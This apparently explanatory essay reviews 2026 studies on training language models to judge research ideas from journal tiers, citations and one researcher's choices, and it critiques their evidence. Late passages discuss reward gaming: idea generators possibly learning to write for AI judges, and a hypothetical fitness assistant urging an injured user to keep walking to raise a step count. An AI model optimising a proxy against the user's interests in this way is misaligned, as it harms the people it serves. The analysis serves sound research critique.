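Expert comparisons of research ideas are much more expensive than comparisons of backflips, but journals have been sorting research for decades. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether a model could learn from the record of those decisions. Individual reviewers agree poorly with one another, but the researchers argue that thousands of decisions together express a field's collective tacit knowledge.

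Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model rewrote each article as a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. Gong and colleagues then *fine-tuned* several models, which means they continued the models' training on examples of one task. Each example paired a pitch with its journal's tier, and each field had between 2,094 and 5,593 examples. The models learned to give the tier without reasoning first.

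The test pitches came from articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would give 25%.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
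| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The fine-tuned models were small, and training three of them for every field cost about 80 dollars and took 72 hours of processor time. Each of the 24 did better than the same model before fine-tuning.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight pitches, and 174 junior researchers. The team tested 11 *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models available in March 2026.

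| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The figure for the expert majority covers only the 89 of 120 pitches on which the vote wasn't tied, while the model judged all 120. The fine-tuned models tended to be more confident when they were right. On the 10% of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using such models for triage, with quick decisions on the confident cases and human review of the rest.

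Reasoning in words did not improve accuracy. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 was right 31.2% of the time when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it answered directly. In management, Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason before choosing a tier. These models reached 40.3%, while those fine-tuned to answer directly scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. Gong and colleagues conclude that "tacit standards do not survive the channel of explicit instruction".

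### Was it the words that failed?

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the 41.6% doesn't measure how well experts judge ideas. The experts had to rate "the quality of this research idea", but the correct answer in the test was the journal's tier, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for quality. An editor who rated a dull idea as dull would have received no credit if the paper had reached a top journal. Papers also get into top journals through careful work and good writing, which the pitches leave out.

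The fine-tuned management models also had 4,479 examples to learn from, while the experts and the frontier models had none. Without examples, the experts and frontier models had to guess where the lines between tiers fell, and many models guessed badly. Six of the 11 frontier models never rated any pitch "limited". Gong and colleagues left examples out of the instructions because publication also depends on things like writing and the choice of reviewers, which would make the examples misleading, but the training examples had the same problem.

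A judge that only has to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier doesn't need to know the boundaries between tiers. Gong and colleagues also ran this test, on 300 pairs of management pitches. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 84.3% |

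Models without labelled examples put more than three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. They probably did poorly with four tiers largely because they had no examples of how the scale was used. Fine-tuning still raised GPT-4.1's score by eight points, so the labels also contained information about the order that it had not learned elsewhere.

The model may have learned to rely on surface cues rather than to recognise good ideas. One of the management journals, *Leadership Quarterly*, is in the "fair" tier, so a model could learn to call pitches about leadership "fair" without judging them. Gong and colleagues reply that if such cues were enough, the untrained models would have done better than guessing. But the labels teach which cue goes with which tier, and the untrained models hadn't been trained on them.

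When one version of the instructions mentioned lists of journals, Gong and colleagues saw frontier models work out which kind of journal would suit each pitch's topic and style. They therefore excluded this version from the main comparison, but a fine-tuned model could make the same match without writing it down. The paper's main description also describes the pitches as free of methods, but both published examples give further clues by mentioning the study's design, such as a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

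Gong and colleagues also tested shorter pitches of 40 to 60 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 dropped only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have relied on details in the longer text. On the seven other fields, the models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38%, so most of what they had learned was specific to management.

General-purpose models that score research from instructions alone may also rely on surface cues. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's scores for articles within each of 15 journals. Higher scores were associated with the word "we" in 11 journals and with "here" in eight. These words can't make an article better, though they may be more common in better articles. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) notes that several models' rankings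 of research match experts' rankings more closely than citation counts do, but suggests that the models may use features unrelated to quality.

The evidence about reasoning is also weaker than it looks. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model received a reward of 1 for choosing the exact tier and 0.3 for choosing a neighbouring one. A model with no information about the answer would average 0.40 by always choosing "strong", which has two neighbours, but only 0.325 by always choosing "exceptional", which has one. The reward therefore favoured the middle tiers, while the test counted only exact matches. The GPT-5.5 comparison avoids this problem, but GPT-5.5 had never been shown the labels, so it had little information to reason from.

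A fairer test would give editors and frontier models a few hundred labelled pitches, or a written account of what separates the tiers, and then have them judge new pitches. Examples might not be enough, since adding them to the scoring sheet in *TASTE* did not improve results on average.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journal tiers. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one had significantly more citations than the other. Their judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A program can check this prediction, so it stands in for the question of which idea is better, which nobody can check.

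The judge gets a pair right only if it picks the correct paper whichever one appears first, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 pairs, training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a frontier model without this training, scored 81.6%, a difference of 11 pairs that could easily be chance. The trained judge did better than GPT-5.4 on mathematics and physics but worse on computer science.

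The result is hard to reconcile with the view that frontier models lack a field's unwritten standard, although GPT-5.4 may have known some of the papers, which date from 2024 or earlier. The trained judge did just as well on papers from 2025, at 83.1%. It still beat the untrained version when the researchers matched the pairs by author and institution, or by topic. It also became better at predicting which of two conference papers had the higher review scores (88.5%, up from 76.8%), so what it learned about researchers' opinions wasn't limited to citations.

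Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model to propose ideas. Given a published paper, the model writes a group of G follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is its win rate:

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) × Σ s(i, j), summed over every other idea j

Here s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j, and 0 if it doesn't. With four ideas, there are six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three earns 2/3. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, because every comparison has one winner. The reward can therefore show which idea the judge prefers, but not whether the ideas are getting better during training.

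Tong and colleagues asked three other AI models to compare ideas from before and after training. On 200 papers, the majority preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when an ordinary small model with no citation training supplied the reward, so much of the improvement didn't depend on citations. The models may have learned to write ideas that appeal to AI judges in general.

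Relying on AI judges makes the evidence circular. The training reward came from one AI judge, and similar models were then used to test whether the training had worked. In another comparison, the trained model's ideas won 54.2% of the time against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with those same three models as judges. GPT-5.4's result suggests that frontier models can predict how researchers receive real papers, but it may not apply to ideas written to win an AI judge's approval. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. Such a test matters because, in the study by Si and colleagues, AI ideas lost their lead once researchers had tried them.

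### Acceptance or citations, and whether to reason

The two studies disagree about which record to learn from and seem to disagree about reasoning.

| | Gong and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The tier of the journal that published an idea | Which of two papers has more citations |
| Whose opinion it records | Editors and reviewers, before publication | Authors of later papers |
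| Training examples | Up to 5,593 per field | 720,341 pairs in the dataset |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Did worse than answering directly | Part of the training throughout |
| Trained model and frontier model | 59.2% and 31.1% (average, management) | 82.7% and 81.6% (best, all fields) |

Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available to reviewers when they decide. The matched pairs in the citation study answer part of this objection. But citations reflect what many researchers found useful, while a journal's decision may depend on an editor and two or three reviewers. Neither citations nor journal decisions show whether a paper's claims were true. Researchers may cite a paper many times to criticise it, or because it introduced a convenient dataset.

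The results on reasoning don't necessarily conflict. The main experiments by Tong and colleagues don't include a judge trained to answer directly, so they show that a model can learn this task while reasoning, but not whether the reasoning helped. Tong and colleagues also had far more data and a reward that matched the test. Training both kinds of judge on the same pairs would settle whether reasoning helps for citations.

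### One researcher's taste from fifteen choices

Journal tiers and citations combine the opinions of many people, but researchers also want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, a paper from October 2026, tried to learn what one person prefers. An AI model scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. A formula then predicts the researcher's choice between proposals A and B:

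preference for A = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments from conditional rules

The weighted sum covers the six criteria, so the same scores can favour A for a researcher who mainly wants novelty and B for one who mainly wants generality. The conditional rules are for preferences that fixed weights can't express.

The system starts with a general version of the formula and improves it using hindsight. During training, a "teacher" model receives information about what happened after a proposal, such as later papers, citations and reviews. If a proposal got a high novelty score only because it claimed to be novel, the teacher can tighten the written rubric to require evidence. A filter rejects revisions that reveal the outcomes, and the finished system uses only the proposal and the literature available at the time. The system then adjusts the general formula to one researcher,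 using 15 of that person's choices and no hindsight.

Seven quantum researchers each made ten more choices as a test. The score was the share of correct predictions, weighted by the researcher's confidence. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right in both orders.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the 15 choices in a prompt | 0.479 |
| Best rival method | 0.642 |
| General formula, not adjusted to the person | 0.680 |
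| Formula adjusted to the person | 0.693 |

Most of the system's advantage came from the general formula. Adjusting the formula to the person added only 0.013, less than one of the 70 test choices if they all count equally. Some people do differ sharply, though, and two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs.

Hindsight seemed to help that formula. With a smaller model, agreement with the reference preferences rose from 53% when the teacher saw only the proposals to 67% when it also saw what happened later. However, the reference preferences came from a panel of AI judges that had seen the same kind of evidence. The improvement shows that a system can use hindsight to write rules that agree more closely with those judges, but not that the rules pick out research that succeeds.

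### Waiting for results

Some work is hard to check when it is delivered but easier to check later. A business plan contains predictions, and after six months many of them have come true or failed. A developer could store the plan, wait, and train on the result. Waiting may not help with other work, such as a broad research programme, because experts can still disagree after several years about whether it was a good bet.

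Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose good ideas succeed 30% of the time and mediocre ones 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a funder would need about 290 projects of each kind. If each project takes two years and costs as much as a researcher's salary, few funders could collect that many. Journal decisions and citations are tempting substitutes because many already exist.

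If a funder always turns down a certain kind of proposal, nobody finds out how those proposals would have turned out, so a model trained on the funder's results can't learn whether they would have worked. Publication records have a similar gap. Every pitch Gong and colleagues used came from a published article, so their results don't show whether the models can recognise ideas that no journal would accept.

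In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for learning from results. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its consequences. A model trained on these judgements can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They would rather base rewards on measurements of the world, such as a language learner's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can still supply rewards if they report consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it tasted good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

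This avoids describing a good cake, but somebody still has to choose what to measure. The height of the Lego block was also a measurement of the world, and it failed as a reward. A fitness assistant rewarded for its user's daily steps might urge someone with a sprained ankle to keep walking. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback change how the system combines its measurements, so that a complaint about pain would make steps count for less. This could work for fitness, where people soon notice the effects. It is less useful for research that takes years or actions too dangerous to try.

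### What a learned standard costs

A model trained on past decisions also learns their biases. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may favour incremental work and established approaches, as reviewers have been found to do. Connections may be another source of bias. *Merit or networks?* (2026) examines whether merit decides where research appears, and measures merit with a model trained to predict journal tiers. The paper acknowledges that this is partly circular. If well-connected economists get into top journals more easily and tend to work on the same topics, the model will learn to treat those topics as signs of quality. The study would then attribute some of the effect of connections to merit.

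Rubrics can be biased too, but people can read them and object. If a fine-tuned model rates a proposal "limited", the applicant has no written criterion to dispute. Asking the model to explain its rating may not help. In Gong and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the model's reasoning sometimes pointed to a different tier from the one it chose.

Learning from examples doesn't always have this drawback. Fan and colleagues' system learned from choices and outcomes but stores the result as written rubrics, rules and weights. A researcher could see that it gives novelty too much weight and lower the number. A language model still produces the scores on the criteria, so only part of the standard is open to inspection. The system did better than rivals that store preferences in forms people can't read, which suggests that making a standard readable needn't reduce accuracy, although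 seven researchers are too few to be sure.

Learned standards also go out of date. In management, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 identified the right tier for 46.7% of the newer pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. The model trained on the older articles called about 50% too many ideas "exceptional". Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards at the top journals and recommend regular retraining.

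A proxy can lose its value faster once people can easily produce it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that complex writing used to go with better research. Manuscripts written with the help of language models have more complex language, but it often disguises weak work. A judge that had learned from older papers to associate complex writing with quality would now overrate these manuscripts.

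Training a model against such a judge could make this worse, as it did with rubrics and weak AI judges. Gong and colleagues used their models only to classify existing ideas, so their accuracy figures don't show whether the models would stay accurate when used as a reward. Tong and colleagues used their judge as a reward, but only other AI models checked the results. Developers could instead have researchers compare some of the new ideas during training, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and stop training when the researchers' verdicts begin to diverge from the judge's. The researchers would be judging untested ideas, so developers would also need to have some of the ideas carried out, including some that the judge had ranked low.
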